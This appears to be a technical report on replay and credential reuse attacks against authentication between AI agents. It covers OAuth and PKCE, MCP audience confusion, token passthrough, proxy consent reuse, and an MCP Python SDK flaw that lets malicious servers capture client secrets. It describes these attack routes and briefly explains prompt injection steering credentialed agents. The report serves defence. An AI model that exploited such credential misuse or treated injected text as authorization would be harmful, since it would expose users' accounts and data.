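# Replay and credential reuse attacks against authentication between AI agents

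## How authentication works between agents, and what a replay is

Authentication between AI agents is how a tool, a service or another agent checks who sent it a request. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. It might read a calendar, query a database, place an order, or hand part of a job to another company's agent. The receiver gets only data over a network, so it relies on a credential to identify the sender, such as a secret string, a token from a login service or a message signed with a private key.

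An attacker can sometimes pass these checks with a genuine credential. Replay means presenting a message or credential after its first legitimate use so that the receiver accepts it again. Credential reuse means that a valid credential is used by a holder, at a service or for a purpose that its issuer did not intend. Both problems, and most of the defences against them, predate AI agents by decades.

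### One booking, several credentials

Suppose a user asks a travel agent program to book a room in Lisbon for a night in May when the user is free. The program checks the user's calendar through a calendar tool, then places an order with the hotel's agent. A careful design uses a different credential for each call.

| Call | Credential | What the receiver can establish |
|---|---|---|
| User to travel agent | Session from the user's login at the travel company | Which customer is asking |
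| Travel agent to calendar tool | Access token from the calendar provider's login service | That the user allowed read access to this calendar |
| Travel agent to hotel's agent | Access token from the hotel's login service | What this caller may do at the hotel |
| The booking order inside that last call | Signature made with the travel agent's private key | Which key signed the order, and that its text is intact |

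An access token is a credential that lets its holder call a particular service for a limited time. A login service, usually called the authorization server, issues the token. The resource server receives it and decides whether to act on the request. A token can also have an audience, which is the service it was issued for. The calendar token's audience is the calendar tool, so the hotel's agent should refuse the token even though it is real. Two standards shape calls like these. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other and exchange tasks.

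Real deployments are often cruder. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that typically identify a whole account. If five of the travel company's programs share one key, the hotel cannot tell which one placed an order and cannot block one without blocking all five.

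### Who, what, unaltered, new

The hotel's agent must establish four things about the order. Authentication establishes who is calling. Authorization determines what that caller may do. A travel agent with a valid identity may still lack permission to cancel bookings. Integrity means that nobody has altered the message since it was sent. Freshness means that the message is new, not a copy of one the hotel has already handled.

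People often confuse authentication with authorization, and OAuth, the usual standard for issuing access tokens, makes that mistake easy. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes OAuth as "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". A calendar token represents a permission, and proving who the user is requires an additional standard, such as OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth.

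Integrity and freshness matter most for replay. The hotel's software checks a signature by running a function on the sender's public key, the message and the signature. None of these inputs depends on the time or on how often the function has run before, so an order that verifies on Monday verifies again on Tuesday. A valid signature therefore proves only that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text at some point. If somebody copies the order "one room, 12 May, 140 euros" and sends it again, the signature is still valid, and a hotel that checks nothing else books a second room. The hotel can establish freshness only if the signed text contains something it can compare with its own clock or records.

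### The 1978 protocol and the old key

The classic example of the problem comes from two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, asked how two computers could open a private conversation across a network that they do not control. They assumed an intruder who can sit on every path, alter or copy messages, replay them and send false ones. In their first protocol every computer shares a secret key with a trusted authentication server. Computer A, wanting to talk to computer B, goes through five messages:

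1. A sends the server its own name, B's name and a nonce, a value that a receiver should accept only once, so that a second appearance reveals a replay.
2. The server creates a new conversation key, K. It sends A the nonce, B's name, K, and a sealed packet for B, all encrypted with A's secret key. The packet holds K and A's name, encrypted with B's secret key.
3. A forwards the packet to B, the only computer that can open it.
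4. B picks a nonce of its own and sends it to A, encrypted with K.
5. A returns that number minus one, also encrypted with K.

The nonce in the server's reply protects A from an intruder who substitutes a recording of an earlier reply to make A use an old key. The packet B receives has no nonce, only a key and a name. Needham and Schroeder recognized that B cannot tell a new packet from an old one unless it remembers indefinitely every key that A has used before. They addressed this with messages 4 and 5, in which B sends an encrypted number and A replies to it. Someone who has only recorded an old packet cannot decrypt the number and so cannot reply.

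That works as long as old conversation keys stay secret. *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) considered what happens when one leaks. An attacker who recorded the packet and later obtained its key can resend the packet and answer B's question, because B encrypts the question with that key. B concludes that it has just agreed a key with A, but as *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* describes, A is not there and the key is an old, broken one. Needham and Schroeder accepted the point. *Authentication Revisited*, a later note by Schroeder, Gifford and Needham, restated the criticism that an enemy could go on pretending to be A indefinitely, and offered a solution.

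Everything B checks in this attack is correct. The packet came from the server, nobody altered it, and the sender knows K. But B has no way to check the packet's age.

Denning and Sacco repaired the protocol by having the server write the time into the packet, so that B can refuse an old one. This also removes the need for messages 4 and 5, but it leaves a smaller weakness. The protocol notes of LSV, a French computer science laboratory, record an attack that Gavin Lowe published in 1997, in which an intruder sends B a second copy of the packet and B accepts it as a request for another session. The intruder needs no key, but must send the copy while the timestamp is still recent. A timestamp limits how old a message can be but does not provide single use, the rule that a verifier records a credential at its first use and refuses it afterwards.

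### What freshness costs

Timestamps have the least overhead of any mechanism, since they add no messages and the verifier stores nothing. But the two clocks have to agree, and *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* notes that they also have to be secure, because anyone who can turn back the verifier's clock can make old messages valid again. The verifier must also choose a validity window, the period during which it accepts a token or signed message. If the window is too short, honest messages fail whenever the network is slow, while a longer window gives an attacker more time to replay a copy. *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* (Neuman and Stubblebine, 1993) reports that most production authentication services by then relied on timestamps despite such concerns. One was Kerberos, a network login system that grew out of Needham and Schroeder's first protocol.

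With a nonce, the sender puts a random value in each message, and the verifier keeps a list of the values it has seen and rejects any repeat. This ensures that each message is accepted only once, but the list grows for as long as old messages remain acceptable. Needham and Schroeder did not want B to have to store such a list. If each message also carries a timestamp, the verifier can forget a value once its message has expired. A hotel chain that receives 200 signed orders a second and accepts each for five minutes needs to remember 200 × 300 = 60,000 values, which takes little memory. Sharing the list is harder, because all of the chain's servers must consult the same one. Otherwise a copy of an order passes at any server that did not see the original.

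A counter needs even less memory. The sender numbers its messages, and the verifier stores only the highest number received so far. Needham and Schroeder suggested starting from a large random number, so that an intruder who had counted the earlier messages still could not guess the next number. Counters suit a single orderly conversation, but they fail when messages arrive out of order, when one side restarts and loses count, or when two running copies of the same agent share a key and send the same number.

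In challenge and response, the verifier picks a fresh nonce and the caller has to return it signed or encrypted, as in messages 4 and 5 above. The two parties don't need a common clock. The challenge can even be a timestamp, as the textbook chapter *Authentication Protocols* explains, because the verifier compares it only with its own clock. The method requires an extra round trip, with both parties online at once. Needham and Schroeder pointed out that electronic mail cannot meet that condition, and neither can an order that waits overnight in a queue. Challenge and response also cannot stop a thief who has the key, as Denning and Sacco's attack shows, because a correct response proves only that the responder holds the key now.

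### An OAuth login, step by step

Before OAuth, a user who wanted the travel agent to read a calendar would have handed over the calendar password. The program could then do anything the user could, and the user could stop it only by changing the password, which would lock out every other program as well. OAuth replaces the password with a token. Version 2.0 dates from 2012, and the October 2026 draft by Hardt and colleagues folds more than a decade of security advice into version 2.1. In its vocabulary the travel agent is the client. The login runs as follows:

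1. The travel agent generates a long random string, the code verifier, and keeps it. It computes a hash of that string, the code challenge, and sends the user's browser to the calendar provider's authorization server with the challenge, its own identifier and the permission it wants.
2. The authorization server logs the user in and asks whether the travel agent may read the calendar.
3. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the travel agent's registered address with an authorization code, a temporary credential. Hardt and colleagues recommend that it last ten minutes at most.
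4. The travel agent sends the code directly to the authorization server, together with the code verifier and its own client credentials if it has any.
5. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 1. If the two match, it issues an access token and, optionally, a refresh token, which the client can later trade for new access tokens.
6. The travel agent attaches the access token to each request to the calendar tool, the resource server.
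7. The calendar tool checks that the token has not expired and that it covers the request, then answers.

The verifier and challenge make up PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The code passes through the user's browser, where other software may see it, and PKCE makes the code useless without the verifier. The challenge is the SHA-256 hash of the verifier, encoded as text. Reversing the hash is infeasible, so someone who sees both the code and the challenge cannot produce the verifier. PKCE also stops an attacker from using a stolen code in a different login, because that login's verifier will not match the challenge tied to the code.

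The authorization code is a single-use credential. If a second valid request arrives with the same code, the authorization server must refuse it and should revoke the tokens it issued for the first request, in case a thief used the code before the rightful client did. Hardt and colleagues add that the server should revoke the tokens only if the second request is valid in every other respect, including the verifier. Otherwise, anyone who saw a code could cancel the honest client's tokens by sending that code in an otherwise invalid request.

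### How long a stolen token lasts

The access token, by contrast, is usually a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. The client is supposed to present it many times, so a second use is not evidence of an attack. A sender-constrained token removes much of this risk because it works only with proof that the presenter holds a particular private key. The defences for a plain bearer token are keeping it secret and limiting its permissions, audience and lifetime. The OAuth documents also use "replay" more loosely than the definition above. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to a stolen token presented to a different resource server, which is credential reuse.

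A token's expiry limits how long a thief can use it. Suppose an authorization server issues a token at 9:00 with a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, the example value in the OAuth 2.1 draft, and a thief copies it at 9:20. The thief has 40 minutes, enough for 4,800 requests at two per second. With a five-minute token, the thief would have at most five minutes and 600 requests. Shorter lifetimes increase traffic, since an eight-hour job needs 8 one-hour tokens or 96 five-minute ones. Expiry matters most where the resource server reads a self-contained token without consulting the authorization server, because the resource server may never be notified that the token has been revoked.

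This limit does not apply to a stolen refresh token. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent the full scope of access granted to the client, and because anyone who successfully replays one can mint new access tokens. The OAuth 2.1 draft gives an example policy under which a refresh token stays valid as long as someone uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, a thief who refreshes every sixth day can keep access for a year with about 60 refreshes, even though each access token expires after an hour.

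A client that has its own credentials must authenticate when it uses a refresh token, so a thief needs those credentials as well. For clients without credentials, the authorization server must either tie the refresh token to a key or use rotation, in which every refresh returns a new refresh token and cancels the previous one. If the thief and the honest client both hold a copy, one of them will sooner or later present a cancelled token. The server cannot tell which of them sent it, so it revokes the live token and the user has to log in again.

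Rotation has two weaknesses that particularly affect agents. It detects a theft only once both the thief and the legitimate client have used the token, so if the travel agent has finished its job and never refreshes again, a thief can keep refreshing unnoticed. Also, if a network fault loses the server's reply, the legitimate client is left with only a cancelled token, and Hardt and colleagues note that it then needs a new login. If this happens overnight, there may be nobody available to log in.

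### The confused deputy

An attacker without a stolen credential can instead get a program to use its own authority on the attacker's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one user gave its name for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

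Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and its user's, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. If users must supply a capability for the output file, they can supply only one they already have.

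The hotel's agent is the same kind of deputy. It has authority over every reservation in the hotel's database, and it takes requests from many outside agents. If one of them asks to change reservation 5012 and the database checks only that the hotel's agent may change reservations, the change goes through no matter whose reservation it is. To catch this, the database must also check whom the hotel's agent is acting for.

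*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only the user, so the service treats the agent as the user. In delegation, the agent has limited authority to act for the user but is still identified separately, typically by a token that names the user as its subject and the agent as the actor. If the travel agent cancels a room with an impersonation token, the hotel's log shows only that the user cancelled it. With a delegation token, the log would also show the travel agent, and the hotel could apply a rule such as "agents may book but not cancel". The issuer can still limit an impersonation token's scope, duration or number of uses.

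The same specification lets a service exchange the token it received for one that suits its next call. The hotel's agent could exchange the incoming token for a narrower one whose audience is the reservation database. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorization server does not authenticate the program requesting the exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. Revoking the original token also does not automatically revoke the new one, so a user who withdraws permission may leave a later service with a working token.

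### What agents change

None of these mechanisms was built for language models, but much of their design carries over. Agents differ from earlier clients in several ways, including how long they run and how widely they operate. Otsuka and colleagues describe agents that start sub-agents and act across organizational boundaries without continuous human supervision. An overnight run needs a refresh token or some other long-lived secret, stored where the program can reach it, and each additional service usually means another credential in the same place. OAuth was originally designed on the assumption that developers knew the addresses of a client's servers when they deployed it. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that this assumption already no longer held in ordinary web use. It holds even less for an agent that picks its tools while it works, because the decision about which login service to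 trust with which secret then comes in the middle of a task.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a workflow can outlast the conditions under which somebody approved it. A message may still be in a queue after the user has withdrawn approval, and a sub-agent may carry on after its parent has changed the plan. A credential can therefore be unexpired even though the reason for issuing it no longer applies.

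An automatic retry can look identical to a replay. Suppose the travel agent sends its order and the connection drops before the hotel replies. The agent does not know whether it has a room, so it sends the same order again. If the hotel accepts the repeated order, the user pays for two rooms. If the hotel refuses it, the agent may write a new order with a new nonce. That order also buys a second room, because the nonce shows only that the message is new and the order passes every freshness check. The usual remedy is to give the purchase its own identifier, which stays the same across retries, and to have the hotel return the original result when it sees that identifier again.

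The last change has the least precedent in the older literature. An agent's model reads web pages, emails and replies from other agents while the program around it holds working credentials. Prompt injection is text planted in such material that the model follows as an instruction. Hardy's compiler had to receive a file name where it expected one, whereas a model can follow instructions in anything it reads, including the description of a hotel room. The resulting request comes from the credential's rightful holder, carries a current token, and reaches the right service for the first time, so neither an audience check nor a nonce will stop it. Zhou and Zhang argue that a document may supply facts the agent needs for its decision but has no authority to approve anything, and that the agent's software has to keep track of which text can only inform and which can authorize after both have entered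 the same model.

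## The Model Context Protocol: tokens accepted by the wrong server

The calendar tool in the Lisbon example could well be an MCP server. An AI application contains an MCP client, which connects to servers that offer it tools, such as one that lists a month's events. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits above 400 million a month, a fourfold increase this year.

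In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the user often chooses a server by pasting its address into a client whose developer may never have heard of it. In a post on client registration, MCP's maintainers say that the number of authorization servers behind such addresses has no limit. The client has to find the right one, identify itself and get a token on the spot. It soon holds tokens for many servers run by strangers, so it matters a great deal whether a token for one server also works at another.

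### From the first refusal to an accepted call

The current rules date from 28 July 2026. Their "must" marks a binding requirement, and their "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer can set aside for good reason. The sequence below follows the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and, for steps 1 to 3, its *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026).

1. The travel agent's MCP client calls the calendar server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401. The refusal usually includes the address of a metadata document and the permissions, or scopes, that the call needs.
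2. The client fetches the document, which lists at least one authorization server that issues tokens for the calendar server. If there are several, the client chooses.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's own metadata. The issuer named there must be identical to the one the client looked up, so a document at an attacker's address that carries an honest issuer's name fails. The client also stops if the metadata shows no support for PKCE.
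4. The client obtains or presents a client ID, by one of the registration methods described below.
5. The client records the issuer and starts the OAuth login with PKCE described in the previous section. Its request also includes a resource parameter, which holds the address of the calendar server.
6. When the code comes back through the browser, the client checks any issuer name in the response against the one it recorded.
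7. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and names the calendar server again in the resource parameter.
8. The client repeats its original call with the token in a header. It must attach the token to every later call as well, and must never put it in the web address.
9. The calendar server validates the token, including its audience, and answers.

An invalid or expired token gets another 401. If the token is valid but lacks a permission, the server should respond with a 403 and list the missing scopes. The client can then ask the user for a new token that covers both the old and new scopes. This lets the client start with read access to the calendar and request write access only when it needs to write.

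The resource parameter, defined in the Resource Indicators standard (RFC 8707), is the addition to the ordinary login that matters most here. The client must send it even to an authorization server that ignores it. The specification recommends that the client give the most specific address it can, because two MCP servers can share a host name and differ only in the path, and a token issued for the host alone might then be accepted by both.

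### A calendar token at the expenses server

Suppose a company's login service issues tokens for two MCP servers, a calendar and an expenses system. At 9:00 an employee allows an AI travel agent to read the calendar, and the login service issues a token that expires at 10:00. At 9:20 the same token arrives at the expenses server. An attacker who controls the calendar server may have copied it, since the agent sends that server the token with every call.

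| Check at server B | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid under the login service's public key | Pass |
| Expiry | 10:00, which is 40 minutes away | Pass |
| Audience | The calendar server | Fail |

If B makes only the first two checks, the token passes, because the company's login service issued it, nobody altered it, and it is still current. B then opens the employee's expenses to the caller, although the employee agreed only to calendar access. If B also checks the audience, it finds that the token was issued for another server and must refuse it with a 401. Checking scopes might also catch the problem, but only by luck, since the calendar token would pass if both servers called their basic permission "read".

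The damage grows with the number of servers. If twelve servers trust one login service and none checks the audience, an attacker who controls one can act at the other eleven as any user who calls the compromised server. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this audience confusion and describes it as the default result when nobody binds tokens to an audience. In this report's terms it is credential reuse, and a nonce would not prevent it because server B has not received the token before.

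The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that resource indicators bind a token to its intended server only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". An authorization server that ignores these indicators may issue tokens that name no particular server. The MCP server must then reject them, unless it has another way to verify that it is the intended recipient. An operator who cannot replace such an authorization server can either lock out every user or keep the product running by skipping the check.

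### Token passthrough

Many MCP servers are a thin layer over an older service. The calendar server, for example, may store no events and fetch them all from the calendar provider's API. The easiest way to build such a server is to take whatever token the client sends and forward it to the API. The MCP security guide calls this token passthrough, and the specification forbids it. An MCP server must not accept a token issued for another service or forward the client's token to an upstream API.

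The two prohibitions are connected. A forwarded token normally works only if its audience is the API, so an MCP server that accepts one has already skipped its own audience check. Anyone with a stolen API token could then extract data through the MCP server. Passthrough also defeats controls such as rate limits when they depend on knowing which service a token was meant for. Dissanayaka adds that passthrough lets somebody replay the token from any server in a chain.

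Token passthrough can also make audit logs misleading. Suppose the travel agent and a note-taking program both use the calendar server, and an event is deleted at 14:05. The provider's log may attribute the deletion to the travel agent, because the token identifies that client, even though the request came from the calendar server. The calendar server's own log may not help, because a token from another login service can be a string the server cannot read, leaving it unable to tell its two clients apart. An investigator then cannot establish whether the travel agent requested the deletion or the calendar server made it unprompted.

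Under the rules, the calendar server acts as an OAuth client and gets its own token from the provider's authorization server, for example through the token exchange described in the previous section. The provider's log then identifies the calendar server, the calendar server's log identifies the travel agent, and the investigator can match the two entries by time. The security guide recommends separate tokens even for a server that only relays requests, because it may need its own controls later, and these are easier to add if the tokens were separate from the start.

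### Five revisions in twenty months

The first revision of the protocol, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization framework. Anyone who put an MCP server on the internet had to devise their own way to check callers or leave them unchecked. The revision of 26 March 2025 added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, which gave clients and servers from different makers a common way to ask a user for permission (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

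That version required MCP servers to log users in and issue tokens themselves, so a team that wanted to offer a calendar tool also had to run a login service. The revision of 18 June 2025 moved logins and tokens to a dedicated authorization server, which clients find through the MCP server's metadata (Parecki, 2025). This let companies put MCP servers behind their existing login systems.

The split created a vulnerability, because an MCP server now tells clients where to log in. A malicious server could send a client to the login service of an honest server. The client would then give the malicious server a token that the honest server accepts. The June changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) cites the risk of malicious servers obtaining access tokens as its reason for requiring clients to use resource indicators. The client has to name the server it is connecting to, so the token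 is bound to the malicious server and the honest server can refuse it.

The Model Context Protocol's revision of 25 November 2025 put more emphasis on connecting clients and servers with no prior relationship. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists support for OpenID Connect's discovery format, which lets clients read the metadata of more login services. The revision's authorization text (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommends a new registration method over the old one. It also requires clients to refuse any authorization server that does not advertise PKCE, which protects against stolen codes, and has servers name the scopes a call needs so that clients don't request more than they use.

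According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions and deprecated the old registration method. It also required clients to check the issuer and to keep the credentials of different authorization servers separate, which addresses the failure described in the next section.

### How a client registers

Before an authorization server can ask a user for consent, it needs a name to display for the client and an address for returning the authorization code. An attacker who controls both can present a malicious program under a trusted name. The simplest way to supply these details is for the developer to register the client in advance, which remains the preferred method under the current rules where such registration exists. However, this is impractical at scale for clients and servers with no prior relationship.

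Dynamic Client Registration automates the process. The client sends its name and return addresses to a registration endpoint, and the authorization server stores them and returns a new client ID. The maintainers' post on client registration lists what went wrong when anyone could do this:

- Each installation usually registers separately, even on two computers of the same user. If 500 employees each run one application on two machines, the administrator sees about 1,000 clients where there is one program.
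- The endpoint accepts writes to a database from callers who have not authenticated, so anyone can flood it.
- The authorization server has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired, and so cannot easily clean up the records.

Client ID Metadata Documents eliminate the stored record. The client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes a short file with the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches this file during login. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the server to check that the ID in the file exactly matches the address, and that the file lists the return address in the login request. All 1,000 installations then share one ID, and the administrator can allow or block the application with one rule. The same ID also works at every authorization server, whereas clients must present credentials from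 a dynamic registration only to the server that issued them.

The July revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration for these mostly operational reasons. It still works with authorization servers that support nothing else, but the Model Context Protocol project (2026) wrote in its release announcement that a future version will remove it.

The new method is weaker for desktop applications than for web applications. For a web application, the address of the file ties the client to a domain that its developer controls. A desktop application receives its authorization code at an address on the user's computer, where another program can listen, and it cannot keep a secret from a user who has the whole program. A malicious local program can therefore present the ID of a well-known application. According to the specification, metadata documents alone cannot prevent this, so the authorization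 server is required to show the user the host name that will receive the code. The maintainers have proposed short-lived signed statements from the developer's servers as a stronger check. The authorization server must also take care when it fetches a file from an address that a stranger supplied, because the address could point to a machine inside the server's network.

### The proxy that reuses an old consent

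Separate upstream tokens bring back Hardy's confused deputy in MCP servers that act as proxies, which pass requests from many clients to one third-party service. To the third party's login service, the proxy is a single client. The security guide documents a failure that requires four conditions at once:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the third party's login service, no matter which MCP client made the request.
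- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
- After the first approval, the login service leaves a cookie in the user's browser and does not ask again.
- The proxy does not ask the user about each new MCP client before it sends the browser to the login service.

The cookie records that the user once approved the proxy, but not which MCP client the approval was for, because the third-party service receives no information about MCP clients. If an attacker registers a client with the proxy and gets the user to open a login link for it, the login service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen. The proxy then sends an authorization code to a client the user has never approved, and the attacker gains the user's access to the third-party service. PKCE does not prevent this, because it ties the code to the client that started the login, which here is the attacker's.

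To fix this, the proxy keeps a list of the client IDs each user has approved and checks it before sending the user to the third party. If the user hasn't approved the client, the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. A cookie that stores the decision must be tied to that client ID, because a cookie that recorded only that the user had consented would let other clients skip the consent page.

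The proxy must also accept only the exact return address that the client registered. It must protect each login with a random value, called state, which it accepts once and then deletes. The security guide suggests that this value expire after about ten minutes. The proxy must not set the value in the browser until the user has approved, because otherwise an attacker could skip the consent page and still arrive with a valid value. With these protections, users sometimes see a second consent screen.

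### Why the protocol dropped sessions

Until July 2026, a client opened a connection with a handshake, and the server could give it a session ID to attach to every later request. According to the project's announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the session tied the client to one machine or forced all of an operator's machines to share a store of sessions. Without sessions, any of the operator's machines can answer any request.

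Clients also used sessions inconsistently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the accepted proposal to remove sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for each tool call, most desktop programs opened one when they started, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A server that kept a shopping basket in the session might therefore lose it before the next call, or share it among every conversation in a window. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the standard's community, describes this sharing as a hazard because instructions from one conversation can influence another through the shared state.

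Servers that need to keep state between calls now use a state handle. A tool that creates a shopping basket returns an identifier for it, and the model passes that identifier as an ordinary argument when it adds an item or checks out. The protocol treats the handle like any other string. In Alexander's example, sub-agents shopping for one order can share a basket while each uses its own browser, which a single session would not allow.

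Because the model has to see the handle, Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of sub-agents. If a server accepts a handle as proof of who is calling, anyone who reads the handle can operate on another user's basket. The specification therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. The recommended method is to store each basket under both the handle and the user ID, take the user ID from the verified access token, and refuse a handle that comes with any other user's token. Alexander compares the handle to a Google document's identifier, which appears in browser histories without giving strangers access.

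This binding separates users, but not two agents that work for the same user. If the travel agent and the note-taking program both carry tokens for one employee, a server that checks only the user ID lets each use the other's handles.

A server without authentication has no user ID to check, so its handles are unavoidably bearer tokens. Alexander advises at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. With 10,000 live baskets numbered somewhere between one and a million, one guess in a hundred would succeed. With 128 random bits, an attacker making a million guesses a second would need around 10²¹ years on average. (One of Alexander's suggested formats, the common UUIDv4, has only 122 random bits, which makes no practical difference.)

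Forkast, a news site, reported that removing sessions shifts security work to individual developers, and that researchers at the security company Akamai had warned of attacks across customer accounts through predictable identifiers. The added work is real, since every developer of a server with state now has to get the binding right. But sessions were not safe by default either. Attackers could also steal or guess session IDs, and the older guidance already had a section on session hijacking.

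### What the rules leave optional

The largest gap is that authorization is optional, so an MCP server with no access control can still conform to the specification. Servers that communicate over HTTP should follow the flow above. A server that runs as a local program on the user's computer should instead take its credentials from its environment. In practice, this often means a long-lived API key in a settings file, and none of the audience rules apply to such a key.

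The MCP rules recommend several protections but do not require them, even where authorization is in use. Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens, but the rules set no maximum lifetime. These servers should also name themselves as issuer in login responses, but clients accept a response without the name if the server has not advertised support for it. Servers should bind handles to users. Authorization servers must, however, rotate the refresh tokens of clients that have no credentials of their own. A later section covers measurements of how many live servers comply with even the mandatory rules.

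The core rules also barely address the replay of individual calls. The client presents an ordinary bearer token, and encryption in transit keeps outsiders from copying it. Each request has an ID, but Alexander explains that it exists only to match responses to requests. A client must not reuse the ID of a pending request, but the server need not store old IDs, so the ID cannot serve as a nonce.

The July revision makes the retry problem from the previous section more pressing. Clients can no longer resume a broken response stream, so a client that loses its connection while waiting has to send the call again as a new request with a new ID. Nothing in the protocol marks the second call as a repeat, so the tool's developer has to add the purchase identifier as a tool argument.

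## The MCP Python SDK flaw: credentials sent to the wrong login service

Early in an MCP login, the client asks a server it may never have dealt with where to log in. The current rules tell the client to check the answer. Until September 2026, the protocol's official Python SDK, a software kit for building MCP servers and clients, did not always do so. The security company Cycode reported the flaw, and The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) described the maintainers' advisory, GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99, on 29 September.

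### What the client gave away

Suppose the travel agent program holds a client ID and a client secret for the calendar provider's login service. It then connects to a new MCP server for restaurant bookings, which an attacker runs. The attacker's server could misdirect an affected client by naming the attacker's own login service, or by supplying login details that carried the real service's name but directed the credentials elsewhere. In both cases the client would send the authorization code, the PKCE verifier and the client secret to the wrong token endpoint, the address where a client exchanges the code for an access token.

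PKCE cannot protect the code here, because the client sends the attacker the verifier along with it. The attacker can present both at the real token endpoint, where the verifier will match the challenge. The single-use rule doesn't help either, since the real service has never received this code before. The attack is therefore credential reuse, not replay. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) also say that PKCE does not solve this family of attacks. Cycode carried out the full exchange in a test and obtained a token with the application's permissions.

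The client secret matters most because it works until somebody changes it, while an authorization code expires within minutes. If a company changes its secrets every 1 January, one stolen on 7 September works for another 116 days. A client that acts for itself needs only the secret to get a token, so a thief who has the secret can keep requesting new tokens. For a client that acts for users, the secret alone doesn't give access to any user's data, but it lets a thief use a refresh token stolen elsewhere.

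### With and without a person present

The SDK has separate login components, called providers, for different kinds of client. The interactive provider sends the user's browser to a login page, and the attack fails unless the user approves. According to Cycode, that page is genuine. The usual advice to check the address before logging in therefore doesn't help, because the misdirection happens in documents that the programs exchange out of the user's sight. An attentive user might still notice that connecting to a restaurant server has opened a calendar login.

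Two other providers serve programs that log in as themselves, such as an overnight job. They show no page and need no approval, so the client connects, looks up where to log in and sends its credential with no person present who might notice. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 for these two providers and 6.5 for the interactive one.

| Provider | Person needed | What the attacker could get | Severity | Is upgrading enough? |
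|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuthClientProvider | A user who approves the login | Code, PKCE verifier and client secret | 6.5 | Yes, once the operator clears old registrations |
| ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider | Nobody | Client secret | 7.5 | No, the developer must also name the login service |
| PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider | Nobody | A signed statement that identifies the client | 7.5 | No, the developer must also name the login service |

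The last provider limits the loss somewhat, because the private key stays with the client. According to the SDK's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, these statements last 300 seconds by default when the SDK signs them itself. In that time, an attacker could still use one to obtain an access token that outlasts it, if the real login service accepts the statement.

### Why upgrading may change nothing

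The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it, and their release notes of 7 September already listed the new checks. Clients are at risk only if they use the SDK's login providers over HTTP and can reach a server that their operator does not fully control. MCP servers built with the SDK, clients that talk to local programs, and clients that attach their own tokens are unaffected.

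A patched client works out which login service it expects before it fetches a service's details, and it refuses details that name a different service. But with the two machine-to-machine providers, the developer may enter a client ID and secret without telling the SDK which service issued them. If a malicious MCP server then names its own login service and that service's details are consistent, the client has nothing to compare them with. According to the advisory, as The Hacker News quotes it, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". That setting names the login service the credentials belong to, and the client then stops if the MCP server directs it to a different one.

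According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the setting becomes compulsory only from version 3.0. Until then, a program without it still runs and uses whichever login service it finds. On version 1.30.0 the only sign of the problem is a deprecation warning, which Python hides by default. An operator can therefore install the fix, see no error and remain exposed. A fourth provider, the deprecated RFC7523OAuthClientProvider, has no such setting, so developers have to replace it.

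Operators also need to delete stored client registrations once, because the old records don't identify which login service they belong to. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, its operator should change the client's secret and revoke its tokens. The only protection for anyone who stays on an old version is to avoid untrusted servers, which severely restricts an agent meant to find its own tools.

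As of 29 September, the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier most vulnerability catalogues use. By early December, it still appeared to have none, and there appeared to be no public reports of an attack. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attack happened, because the real login service would have logged a valid code, a matching verifier and the correct secret, as in a normal login.

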